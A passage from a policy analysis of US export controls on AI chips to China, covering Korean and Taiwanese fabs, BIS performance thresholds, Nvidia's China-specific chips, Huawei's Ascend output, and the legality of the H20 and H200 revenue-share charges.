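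The effect on Chinese toolmakers worries American firms more. AMEC already supplies YMTC, but approval from Samsung or SK Hynix would help it sell to chipmakers elsewhere. An analyst quoted by Reuters says Chinese tools can cost 20 to 30 percent less than foreign ones. Doubt about next year's licence is enough to make a Korean firm test Chinese tools, and a refusal would leave it little choice but to buy them.

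A licence lasting several years, with caps on both wafers and layers, would probably serve Washington better than any of these three arrangements. The owners would have time to plan an upgrade and recover its cost, and BIS could still revoke the licence if they broke the terms. A future administration could still reverse the policy, as happened with VEU status.

### South Korea's mixed interest

Samsung and SK Hynix make about two-thirds of the world's memory chips, according to PBS. Their most serious Chinese rivals are YMTC in NAND and CXMT in DRAM, and controls on chipmaking tools slow both. South Korea therefore does best if Washington keeps the controls strict and exempts Korean factories from them. 고 (2026), in *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동*, similarly describes the MATCH Act as a burden on the Korean plants in China that could also help their owners stay ahead. The burden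 may be lighter than the firms fear, since both April texts generally exempt existing foreign-owned factories.

The memory shortage caused by the AI boom also helped, because Samsung and SK Hynix could sell elsewhere much of what they might have sold to China. This is now less true of NAND. Its prices fell across all product lines in November 2026, and TrendForce expects supply to exceed demand in 2027. In a glut, the Korean firms would need their Chinese customers more, but they would also have more reason to want YMTC held back.

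The Korean chipmakers' clearest loss from the export controls is in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Reuters reported in August 2024, citing a source, that China had provided about 30 percent of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of that year. A US rule issued in December 2024 ended most of Samsung's direct HBM sales to China. SK Hynix had less to lose because Nvidia was buying most of its HBM. Samsung's memory could still reach China inside Nvidia's H20 processor, so Samsung stood to benefit if Washington approved H20 exports.

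The lost HBM customers may also be hard to win back. According to Tom's Hardware's *China’s CXMT and YMTC to memory output*, Chinese HBM will probably trail the newest Korean types but may be good enough for China's own AI systems. A Chinese buyer that has redesigned its processors around CXMT's memory has little reason to return to Samsung.

The factories make South Korea cautious about export controls. Chinese authorities can inspect them, tax them and decide how quickly they get permits, and Samsung can't move its Xi'an factory to Korea. If Seoul adopted controls on Chinese chipmakers in its own name, Beijing could punish Korean firms inside China. Seoul can distance itself somewhat from controls that Washington imposes. When BIS withdrew VEU status, the Chinese commerce ministry, MOFCOM, blamed American "selfishness" and not South Korea.

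### Taiwan and the dies that reached Huawei

Taiwan has less to lose in China than South Korea does. Chinese customers provided about 20 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2019 and 9 percent in 2025, while North American customers provided about three-quarters. Taiwan also depends on the United States for most of its weapons and for any help it might get against a Chinese attack, although no treaty guarantees that help. Taiwan loses little by complying with American controls compared with what it would risk in a dispute with the United States.

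TSMC's worst trouble over the controls came from failing to find out who its customer was. In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor, and found a die (the piece of silicon that carries the circuits) made by TSMC. American rules had barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei since 2020. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had ordered a matching die in its own name but denied any business relationship with Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and informed the US government.

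Officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies. Huawei's next processor, the 910C, combines two of them, so Huawei had enough for about a million processors before losses in packaging. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Some analysts thought that estimate too low, but if it was right, one undetected customer had supplied Huawei with enough dies for about five years' worth of processors.

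Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. The law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the sales, so a penalty that large would imply sales of at least $500 million. A billion dollars is about 1 percent of TSMC's 2024 revenue, and losing Chinese business may cost it more. In November 2024 BIS ordered TSMC to stop shipping AI chips of 7 nm or finer to Chinese customers. Two months later BIS told foundries, the factories that make chips for other companies, to presume that any logic chip at 16 nm or below was a restricted AI processor. A foundry could overcome this presumption if BIS trusted the chip's designer, or if an approved packaging firm confirmed that the chip had too few transistors to be restricted.

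*젠슨황發 美반도체 수출 규제에 삼성·TSCM도 부담* (이, 2026) reports that in November 2026 BIS began requiring foundries and packaging firms to get a licence to export certain advanced chips to any country if the designer is neither approved nor authorised. Samsung, which also runs a foundry business, and TSMC told Chinese customers that they would pause some shipments while they applied for licences.

박 (2026), in *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단*, reports that the Financial Times identified two of Samsung's Chinese customers, Baidu's chip unit Kunlun and TikTok's owner ByteDance. The size of the pause in shipments is unknown. Some phone chips also need a licence, and one industry source expected Washington to grant those licences but thought the wait could disrupt production. If the rule works, it will catch the next company like Sophgo, but it will also delay many ordinary phones.

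### Tariffs in the same negotiation

Both governments were bargaining with Washington over tariffs while their firms waited for licences. In July 2025 South Korea obtained a 15 percent rate by promising to invest $350 billion in the United States. Taiwan first faced a 20 percent rate, then agreed on 15 percent in January 2026, with $250 billion of investment by Taiwanese companies and another $250 billion in credit guarantees. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs to which those rates applied. Tariffs on chips rest on a separate national security law, so Washington could still threaten to impose them.

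Taiwanese firms that build factories in the United States won allowances to import chips free of those tariffs. The United States had already promised South Korea terms no worse than those it gave any country with at least as large a chip trade, which in practice meant Taiwan. The Commerce Department handles both the chip tariff investigations and the export licences, so it could trade concessions on one for concessions on the other.

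Pledges to invest in the United States have not reliably protected the Korean factories in China. President Lee Jae Myung visited the White House on 25 August 2025, and Korean companies announced $150 billion of US investment during the trip. BIS withdrew the factories' VEU status four days later. A Korean negotiator who wants to keep the Xi'an and Wuxi factories running should ask for the licence terms in the same document as the investment pledge.

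Taiwan's main dispute with Washington is over how much chipmaking stays on the island. Many Taiwanese believe the island's factories give the United States a reason to defend it. In September 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, proposed that American factories make half the chips the United States needs from Taiwan. Taiwan's vice premier said her government had not discussed such a split and would not agree to it.

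## Setting performance limits that Nvidia designed around

TSMC makes Nvidia's processors in Taiwan, but American law determines which of them Nvidia can sell to China. Since 2022 the US has restricted these sales mainly by setting numerical limits on how fast a chip computes or moves data. These limits are easy to check, but they also let designers see exactly how good a chip can be before it needs a licence. Nvidia has designed several chips to fall just inside the limits, and BIS has rewritten them more than once in response.

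### Slower links: the A800 and H800

BIS's main measure of a chip is its total processing performance:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. Chips do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so multiplying the speed by the bit length makes results at different lengths roughly comparable. If a chip supports several lengths, the highest result counts, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 312 × 16, or 4,992.

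Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China if its TPP was at least 4,800 and its links to other chips could carry at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s). The A100 reached both thresholds. So did the newer H100, with a TPP of about 15,800 and links of 900 GB/s.

A chip needed a licence only if it met both the computing-speed and link-speed thresholds, so Nvidia only had to get below one of them. Getting the H100's total processing performance (TPP) under 4,800 would have meant cutting its computing speed by about 70 percent. Nvidia instead slowed the links between chips to 400 GB/s and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800.

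Links matter because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Slow links make the chips wait longer, but programmers can reduce the waiting by having chips compute while they exchange data and by keeping the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips. BIS concluded that the modified chips offered "nearly comparable" training capability. Nvidia sold the H800 for almost seven months before the US government blocked it, according to *The H20 Problem* by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that opposes most of these sales. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models largely on H800s and H20s.

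### Performance density and the H20

In October 2023 BIS dropped the link test and added one based on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres. The area excludes memory and dies made with older, flat transistors.

BIS wanted to control chips with a TPP as low as 1,600, because a buyer could train a large model on many weaker chips. CSET points out that a limit of 1,600 alone would also have caught discontinued data-centre chips and gaming chips. Newer designs do more work per square millimetre, so density helps to separate them from old ones. The limits for data-centre chips were:

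| TPP | Performance density | Export to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, usually refused |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, usually refused |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Application 25 days before shipment |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | Application 25 days before shipment |
| Anything lower | | No licence |

A seller can't avoid the limits by splitting a processor into several small ones on the same circuit board, because BIS adds them together.

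The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it had worked extensively on these limits with its technical advisory committees, which include people from industry. Their advice makes a rule less likely to restrict ordinary products by accident. It may also give chip firms some idea of where a limit will fall.

Nvidia responded quickly. In November 2023 the chip research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia already had samples of three new products for China, the H20, L20 and L2. Each was just inside a different limit.

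| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Nearest limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.1 | Density of 3.2 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | TPP of 1,600 |

The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, which is 1.3 percent below the limit of 2,400. Its die measures about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 needs a die of at least 750 square millimetres to keep its density below 3.2. Nvidia already had a large enough die in the H100, and the H20 uses the same die with part of it switched off. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* reports that 78 of the die's 144 processing blocks are active. BIS counts the area of the whole die, including the inactive blocks, which lowers the density.

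The "28% lower performance" in that headline comes from a general benchmark and badly understates the difference for AI. The H20 does about 85 percent fewer 16-bit matrix operations per second than the H100. The disabled blocks explain far less than that, so Nvidia must also have slowed the blocks it left on.

### Why the H20 was still good at running models

Neither TPP nor density accounts for memory. Nvidia equipped the H20 with 96 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory that delivers 4,000 GB/s, compared with about 3,350 GB/s for the standard H100.

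A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the processor has to read nearly all the model's parameters from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 70 gigabytes. The H20 can read 4,000 gigabytes a second, or the whole model about 57 times. The H100 can read it about 48 times a second, so the H20 writes roughly a fifth faster when serving one user. SemiAnalysis similarly estimates that the H20 runs language models more than 20 percent faster than the H100.

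Each token takes about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion in all. The H20 can do 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, enough for about 2,100 tokens per second, so arithmetic is not the bottleneck here. A data centre can use the spare arithmetic capacity to serve many users each time the chip reads the parameters. The H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 users, and the H100 at almost 300, though real systems must also store each user's conversation, which changes these numbers. The H100 is still far better for training and for reading long prompts, because both need much more arithmetic per byte read.

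### The letters of April 2025

In April 2025 BIS restricted the H20 by writing to the companies instead of publishing a rule. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025) reports that Nvidia told its investors the reason was the risk that the chip would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The same restriction applied to AMD's MI308.

The criteria became public because Intel passed them to its Chinese customers. According to Asia Business Daily's *NVIDIA and AMD Followed by Intel... US Expands Export Controls on China*, citing the Financial Times, a chip needed a licence if it exceeded any of three bandwidth limits: 1,400 GB/s for memory, 1,100 GB/s for other connections, or 1,700 GB/s for both combined. The H20's memory bandwidth was nearly three times the limit. A chip at the new memory limit could read the 70-gigabyte model only 20 times a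 second.

Nvidia expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion for H20 inventory and purchase commitments. Designing a chip to fit one country's limit is risky because the chip may be hard to sell anywhere else when the limit changes.

### Blackwell designs for China

Nvidia then prepared two Blackwell-based chips for China (Blackwell is the generation after the H100). Reuters reported in August 2025 that the RTX6000D used ordinary graphics memory with a bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s, just below the April limit.

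The other, the B30A, would have needed a change of policy before Nvidia could sell it. TweakTown's *NVIDIA Blackwell B30A being prepped for China* describes it as half of Nvidia's B300, with one die instead of two, and lists the B300 at 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. Half of that, times four bits, gives the B30A a TPP of 30,000, more than six times the level at which BIS usually refused a licence. President Trump declined to allow it, according to IFP.

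Halving a chip's performance does little to limit a buyer who can afford twice as many chips. IFP estimated that a training cluster of B30As would cost only about 20 percent more than an equally powerful cluster of B300s, and that Chinese state subsidies could easily cover the difference.

### The January 2026 rule and the H200

In January 2026 Washington raised a performance limit. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security reviews licence applications for China case by case if the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. Chips at or above either limit still face a presumption of denial, as do sales to Chinese companies' data centres in most other countries.

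The rule gives two chips as examples, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 has the same die as the H100, and so the same TPP of about 15,800, but more memory bandwidth, at 4,800 GB/s. Both figures are about a quarter below the limits. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, so BIS seems to have based the limits on AMD's chip. The B30A would have exceeded the TPP limit.

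This rule also makes it much harder to design a chip for China alone. It covers only products that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published it. The total TPP of a product sent to China can't exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers, so a chip with no American customers can't be sent to China under the rule.

The seller must certify that the exports won't delay any American order. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment, so chips made in Taiwan must pass through the United States first. The buyer must screen the customers who rent the chips remotely. By mid-July 2026 Nvidia had shipped only a small number of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

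### Huawei's chips in 2026

Huawei's main AI chip of 2026 is the Ascend 950, which comes in two versions with the same computing dies but different memory. The TPP figures below are calculated from published speeds, which for the Ascends and the B300 come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power.

| | TPP | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 8,000 | 1,600 GB/s |
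| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 4,000 GB/s |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 GB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 GB/s |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 8,000 GB/s |

The 950PR may be somewhat slower in practice. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* gives the card built around it 1,560 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which is a TPP of about 6,200. That is still more than twice the H20's. But the H20 has memory two and a half times as fast, so it should be better at generating answers. The 950DT matches the H20 in memory and is much faster at arithmetic. Both versions of the 950 have more bandwidth than the April 2025 letters let Nvidia sell without a licence.

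Huawei is much further behind in volume. Epoch AI estimates that it will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million processors. Weighted by TPP, Huawei's output would equal about 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's total of about 23 million.

The main constraint is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Half of Huawei's 1.5 million chips are 950PRs, which probably use slower memory that Chinese firms can make in quantity. Another 430,000 are older 910Cs that depend on foreign HBM, some of it smuggled and some bought before the December 2024 controls. Only about 240,000 chips use Chinese HBM. Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026, and thinks Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei had only Chinese HBM.

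These are modelled estimates with wide margins, and comparing chips by TPP ignores software and networking. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, which makes its real position worse than estimated, though its networking may partly compensate. Huawei already connects 384 chips into one fast system and plans systems of 8,192, while Nvidia's standard rack has 72. However, data moving between distant chips in the largest Huawei systems has to cross shared links, and Huawei hasn't published the figures needed to judge how much this slows the systems.

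### Where to set the limit

The limits so far have been fixed numbers. BIS could instead allow chips up to the level of the best Chinese one, or raise the limit as Nvidia's chips improve, keeping it, say, two generations behind. The table shows the highest TPP each approach would allow.

| Limit | Late 2026 | Late 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at the October 2023 level | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| Fixed at the January 2026 level | 21,000 | 21,000 |
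| Huawei's newest chip | 8,000 | 32,000 |
| Two Nvidia generations behind | 15,800 | 54,000 |

The 2028 figure for Huawei is for the Ascend 970, based on the plan described in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*. The last row assumes that Nvidia's newest generation is Rubin in 2026 and Feynman in 2028, which would allow the H200 in 2026 and the B300 in 2028.

A fixed limit is easy to plan around, and it becomes stricter as the best chips improve, without any new decision. The H20 had 15 percent of the H100's TPP in 2023 but has about 4 percent of the B300's today. But Chinese chips eventually pass a fixed limit. If Huawei keeps to its plan, its chips will pass even the January 2026 limit by the end of 2028, and the limit would then bar Nvidia from selling chips slower than those China can make.

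Tying the limit to the best Chinese chip avoids this, but it requires deciding which chip is best. Epoch AI calls the 950 Huawei's most powerful, yet its own totals imply that the older 910C has a higher TPP, about 12,500. Huawei gave the 950 smaller dies, probably because SMIC struggles to make large ones without defects. TSMC made many of the 910C's dies, which China obtained by evading the controls, so a limit based on the 910C would reward that evasion.

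The limit would also depend on Huawei's announcements. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that the first Ascend 960 should arrive in early 2027, and that 4,096 of them will perform 8 billion billion 8-bit operations per second. That is a TPP of about 15,600 per chip, almost exactly the H200's. If BIS accepted announced figures, Huawei could loosen American controls just by announcing a chip. BIS should at least require test results from chips on sale and evidence that Huawei can make them in large numbers.

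A limit set two generations behind Nvidia's latest chips keeps China behind by a roughly constant amount of time. It also lets Chinese firms buy chips much more powerful than anything Huawei makes, both today and in 2028. Because the limit depends on Nvidia's release dates, the company could gain permission to sell China a better chip by launching a new generation early.

A limit that keeps changing is harder for allies to match. Japan controls processors with a TPP of 6,000 or more, which already differs from the American thresholds, and it would have to amend its rules each time Washington changed its limit.

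None of these per-chip limits controls how many chips China buys, and seven H20s have more TPP than one H200. Washington has started to limit quantity, with the 50 percent cap in January 2026 and the November rule that adds up TPP across a whole data centre. Those limits probably matter more than whether the per-chip limit is 15,000 or 21,000.

### Do compliant chips hold Huawei back?

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told the Associated Press in summer 2026 that Nvidia had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before export controls, and that the United States should protect its security but also compete and maximise exports (*Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall*, 2026). Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports that he resigned that November. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, made a related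 argument in the bureau's H200 announcement, saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

The argument depends largely on software. Programmers who use Nvidia's chips write for its software, CUDA, and find it hard to switch. If they have to use Huawei's Ascend chips, they find faults in Huawei's software that Huawei can then fix. Epoch AI describes how this could help Huawei improve faster than its hardware would lead one to expect, though it thinks the process has barely begun. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia.

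Nvidia has lost ground in China. TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports market shares from the research firm IDC for the first half of 2026, and AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026) gives the same figures as 678,000 chips for Nvidia and 572,000 for Huawei. Chip counts are a poor measure of computing power. Nvidia's count is also hard to reconcile with its accounts, which show very little data-centre revenue from China. IDC may be counting chips that distributors already held or that reached China through other countries.

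Critics reply that American chips don't replace Huawei's. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* argues that Huawei can't meet Chinese demand, so each Nvidia chip adds to China's total, and that Beijing will make its companies buy domestic chips whatever Washington does. IFP estimates that with no exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much computing power from chips made in 2026 as China. Unrestricted H200 exports would reduce that to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. Exports have stayed far below that level because the January rule caps sales and Beijing restricts imports. But even 100,000 H200s would add the equivalent of about 11 percent of Huawei's 2026 output.

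IFP also warns that when supply is short, making H200s for China uses memory and packaging capacity that could go to newer chips for American customers. BIS tries to prevent this with the seller's certification, but outsiders would find it hard to check how Nvidia would otherwise have used its share of TSMC's production.

For now, the critics have the better evidence, and some of it comes from Huawei. Eric Xu, its rotating chairman, said in November 2026 that Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in China by Huawei's own count. He also said that Huawei couldn't make enough chips to meet demand at home, according to the Chinese news report *华为中国份额反超英伟达* (凤凰网, 2026). A company that sells every chip it can make loses few sales to Nvidia. Nvidia's argument would be stronger if Chinese memory makers ended the HBM shortage, because Huawei would then have spare chips and an H200 sale could replace an Ascend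 sale.

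## Allowing sales for a share of the revenue

Until 2025, the US government charged nothing for export licences and approved or refused sales on security and foreign policy grounds. In August 2025 it began asking for a share of the revenue too, first 15 percent on Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, then 25 percent on the H200. This has probably raised little money so far, mainly because China rejected most of the chips. It has also made the government's position with its allies more awkward, because it was asking them to give up sales to China while taking a share of the revenue from American ones.

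### The H20, from a ban to 15 percent

On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and a few days later that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold chips and purchase commitments, according to Game Industry Library (2025), which summarises the company's accounts. The charge was $1 billion less than the maximum Nvidia had expected, because it could reuse some parts. AMD's charge for the MI308 was about $800 million.

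On 14 July Nvidia announced that the US government had promised to grant licences for the H20 after all. The announcement didn't mention a payment. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, connected the change to a trade truce in which China resumed exports of rare earth magnets, so the government used H20 sales to bargain with China before it sought a share of the revenue.

The Commerce Department issued no licences for three weeks. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, met President Trump on 6 August, and the department began issuing them two days later. On 10 August the Financial Times reported that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their Chinese revenue from the two chips. Trump confirmed the deal the next day. He called the H20 obsolete and said he had asked for 20 percent before Huang talked him down to 15.

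Nobody published the agreement. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said on 12 August that the Commerce Department was still working out the agreement's legality and mechanics. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that officials expected the government to receive 15 percent or more of the revenue from licensed H20 sales, but had not issued a regulation requiring it.

By then Beijing was discouraging purchases. On 31 July China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to answer claims that the H20 contained a "backdoor", which Nvidia denied. In August Chinese officials urged companies to avoid the chip. The Financial Times reported that they had taken offence at Lutnick's televised remark that the United States should sell China enough to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. Nvidia told its suppliers to stop work on the H20.

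By late October 2025, Nvidia had earned only about $50 million from licensed H20 sales. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that "sizable purchase orders never materialized". Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025) records that she blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China.

Fifteen percent of $50 million is $7.5 million, less than 0.2 percent of what Nvidia had written off. The Treasury may never have received even that. Huang later testified that Nvidia had never before paid the government a fee or a share of revenue, according to BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026). AMD sold more, with about $390 million of MI308 sales to China in the last quarter of 2025. Fifteen percent of that would be about $58 million, and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, had said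 the company was ready to pay.

### Was the 15 percent legal?

The US Constitution says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The government may charge exporters for a service, but the charge has to match the service. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because it was based on the value of the cargo rather than the ship's use of the harbour. A 15 percent share of revenue also rises with value, and the government provided no service in return except the licence.

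Nvidia's agreement to pay may not resolve the objection. The company could not sell the chip without agreeing, and American courts are wary when a government makes a permit conditional on something the Constitution forbids it to demand directly.

The government had a better reply available, based on where the chips are made and shipped. TSMC makes the H20 in Taiwan, and in 2025 the chips could go from there to China without entering the United States. It's far from obvious that such a chip is "exported from any State", even though American export law covers it under the foreign direct product rule. No court has decided the question.

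The second objection looks the hardest to answer. It rests on a statute, and the administration can't answer it by pointing to where the chips are made. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. The administration could argue that it charged for the sale and not for the application, but that distinction is weak if a company that refused to pay would not have received the licence.

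The lack of a published rule is probably less of a legal problem than it seems, because Congress has exempted export controls from most of the procedures that other regulations must follow. But it was a serious practical problem, because outsiders couldn't tell whether the charge applied to the chip alone or to a whole server, or whether other companies could get the same terms. Allied governments also had no U.S. text to compare with their own licensing rules.

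These arguments stayed out of court. Nvidia and AMD were the companies best placed to sue, and they wanted the licences.

### Turning the share into a tariff

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that the United States would receive 25 percent of the revenue. This time the administration found a legal basis in the BIS rule of January 2026, under which China-bound H200s enter the United States for testing.

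On 14 January Trump placed a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows tariffs on imports that threaten national security. His proclamation applies the tariff only to chips within narrow ranges of computing power and memory bandwidth, which cover the H200, AMD's MI325X and very few others. It exempts chips for American data centres, research, repairs and several other domestic uses, so the tariff falls mostly on chips bound for China.

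Importers can normally get most of a duty refunded if they re-export the goods. The 25 percent duty on the H200 therefore raises money only if importers can't claim that refund.

| Objection | 15% on the H20 | 25% on the H200 |
|---|---|---|
| It taxes exports | Charged on the export, but the chips need not enter the US | Charged on the import, but mainly on chips about to leave |
| It is a fee for a licence | Probably yes | Customs collects it, separately from the licence |
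| There is no published rule | True | A proclamation and a BIS rule |

The tariff supplies the missing rule and makes the statutory objection much weaker. Its effect on the constitutional objection is less clear. Because H200s now pass through the United States for testing, they leave from an American state, and a lawyer can no longer argue that the Export Clause is irrelevant to them. The government has to argue instead that the duty isn't a tax on exports because it charges the duty when the chip arrives rather than when it leaves. Courts have sometimes looked past such formal distinctions. In *Fairbank v. United States* (1901), the Supreme Court treated a stamp tax on export shipping documents as a tax on the exports themselves.

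Section 232 is also an odd legal basis for the tariff. Congress meant it for imports that endanger the country, such as foreign steel that might ruin domestic mills. The H200s bound for China enter the United States only because BIS requires it, and any danger they pose comes from their export. The tariff would probably still survive a challenge, because American courts have long given presidents wide discretion under Section 232, and the Supreme Court left the statute intact when it struck down the emergency tariffs in February 2026.

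Huang's description of the charge doesn't help the government. According to BigGo Finance, he told Congress that the 25 percent was a licensing fee for inspecting the technology. The 2018 Act forbids licensing fees, and an inspection costs about the same whether the chip sells for $10,000 or $60,000. He also said Nvidia would comply with a charge that went through proper procedures and applied to the whole industry, but this one covers only two chips.

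### Two negotiations with the president

Huang gave that testimony to members of two House committees on 1 December 2026, according to CBS News' *Read the full transcript of Jensen Huang's closed-door interview with House committees* (2026). He had resigned in November but was back in his post by then. *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) quotes the transcript, in which Huang said, "President Trump started at 50 percent". Huang thought that was too high and suggested 15 percent. The president then decided on 25 percent, and Huang accepted.

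This differs from Trump's August 2025 account, in which he first asked for 20 percent and settled for 15, because the two men were describing different deals.

| Deal | Who described it | Trump asked | Huang offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20, August 2025 | Trump, August 2025 | 20% | 15% | 15% |
| H200, December 2025 | Huang, December 2026 | 50% | 15% | 25% |

The final rates distinguish the H20 and H200 negotiations, since only the H200 deal ended at 25 percent. Cameron also ties the testimony to the H200. Huang's offer of 15 percent makes sense in the H200 negotiation because he had already accepted that rate for the H20. The opening bid of 50 percent was therefore for the H200.

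Both accounts are recollections by men with an interest in how the bargaining looks, but they agree that the president named a percentage and the head of the company countered with a lower one. Neither man described any attempt to work out what risk the chips posed or how a payment would reduce it.

### Licences for 580,000 chips, and few deliveries

The H200 then followed much the same course as the H20. Chinese officials at first blocked imports and later let in small quantities. Nvidia forecast no data-centre computing revenue from China for February to April 2026. Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that by mid-July BIS had licensed a wider group of buyers but deliveries were still negligible. In August Nvidia disclosed its first small sales, and BigGo Finance reports that Nvidia wrote off $400 million of excess H200 stock.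 For the next quarter, Nvidia again forecast no data-centre computing revenue from China.

That forecast was wrong. Kress, by then interim chief executive, told investors on 17 November that Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of "licensed Hopper data centre products" in the quarter to 25 October, and that it had stopped shipping them. Both statements appear in *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of a Reuters story.

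Nvidia's $2.4 billion figure covers Hopper chips, a generation that includes both the H200 and the H20, although some accounts treat it all as H200 revenue. The H20 also needs a licence, so $2.4 billion is the most that the H200 can have brought in. Most of it probably came from H200s, given how thoroughly Beijing had discouraged the H20. The $2.4 billion was only 2.2 percent of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter.

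Reuters reported at the end of 2025 that Nvidia was offering the H200 to Chinese customers at about $27,000 each. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 chips. Washington had approved ten buyers, and Reuters also reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 chips, which is consistent with that total.

The stockpile in Hong Kong is harder to explain. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites two people who said that about 600,000 H200s were waiting there in early November. At $27,000 each, they would be worth about $16 billion, nearly seven times what Nvidia reported selling to China in the quarter. Nvidia may not yet have counted them as sold, or it may have recorded them as sales to server makers based elsewhere. The estimate could also be too high. Each chip needed a licence to reach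 Hong Kong, which American law treats as part of China, and the estimate slightly exceeds the number of chips that Washington had licensed.

On 19 November, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released Commerce Department files showing licences for nearly 580,000 H200s. If Nvidia delivered about 89,000, some 15 percent of the licensed chips reached their buyers. Beijing's import policy therefore kept more H200s out of mainland China in 2026 than American licensing did.

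Chinese technology companies wanted the chips, but their government did not want to depend more on American suppliers. Beijing could let in a few tens of thousands of chips to relieve the worst shortages at its largest companies and still protect Huawei's market.

Kress gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent. As far as the public record shows, the United States had not withdrawn the licences. With a large stock already in Hong Kong, Nvidia had little reason to send more, and Huang's resignation had led Congress to scrutinise its Chinese business closely. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said only that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace" (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026).

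### What 25 percent could have raised

The most the charge could have raised depends on the chip's price. One possible price is Nvidia's reported offer of $27,000. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports that a Chinese university bought two H200 cards in October 2026 for 437,350 yuan each (about $62,000 at seven yuan to the dollar). That price includes any reseller markup during the shortage, so it overstates Nvidia's revenue per card.

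| Sales | Value | 25 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper sales reported for August–October 2026 | $2.4bn | $0.6bn |
| All 580,000 licensed H200s at $27,000 | $15.7bn | $3.9bn |
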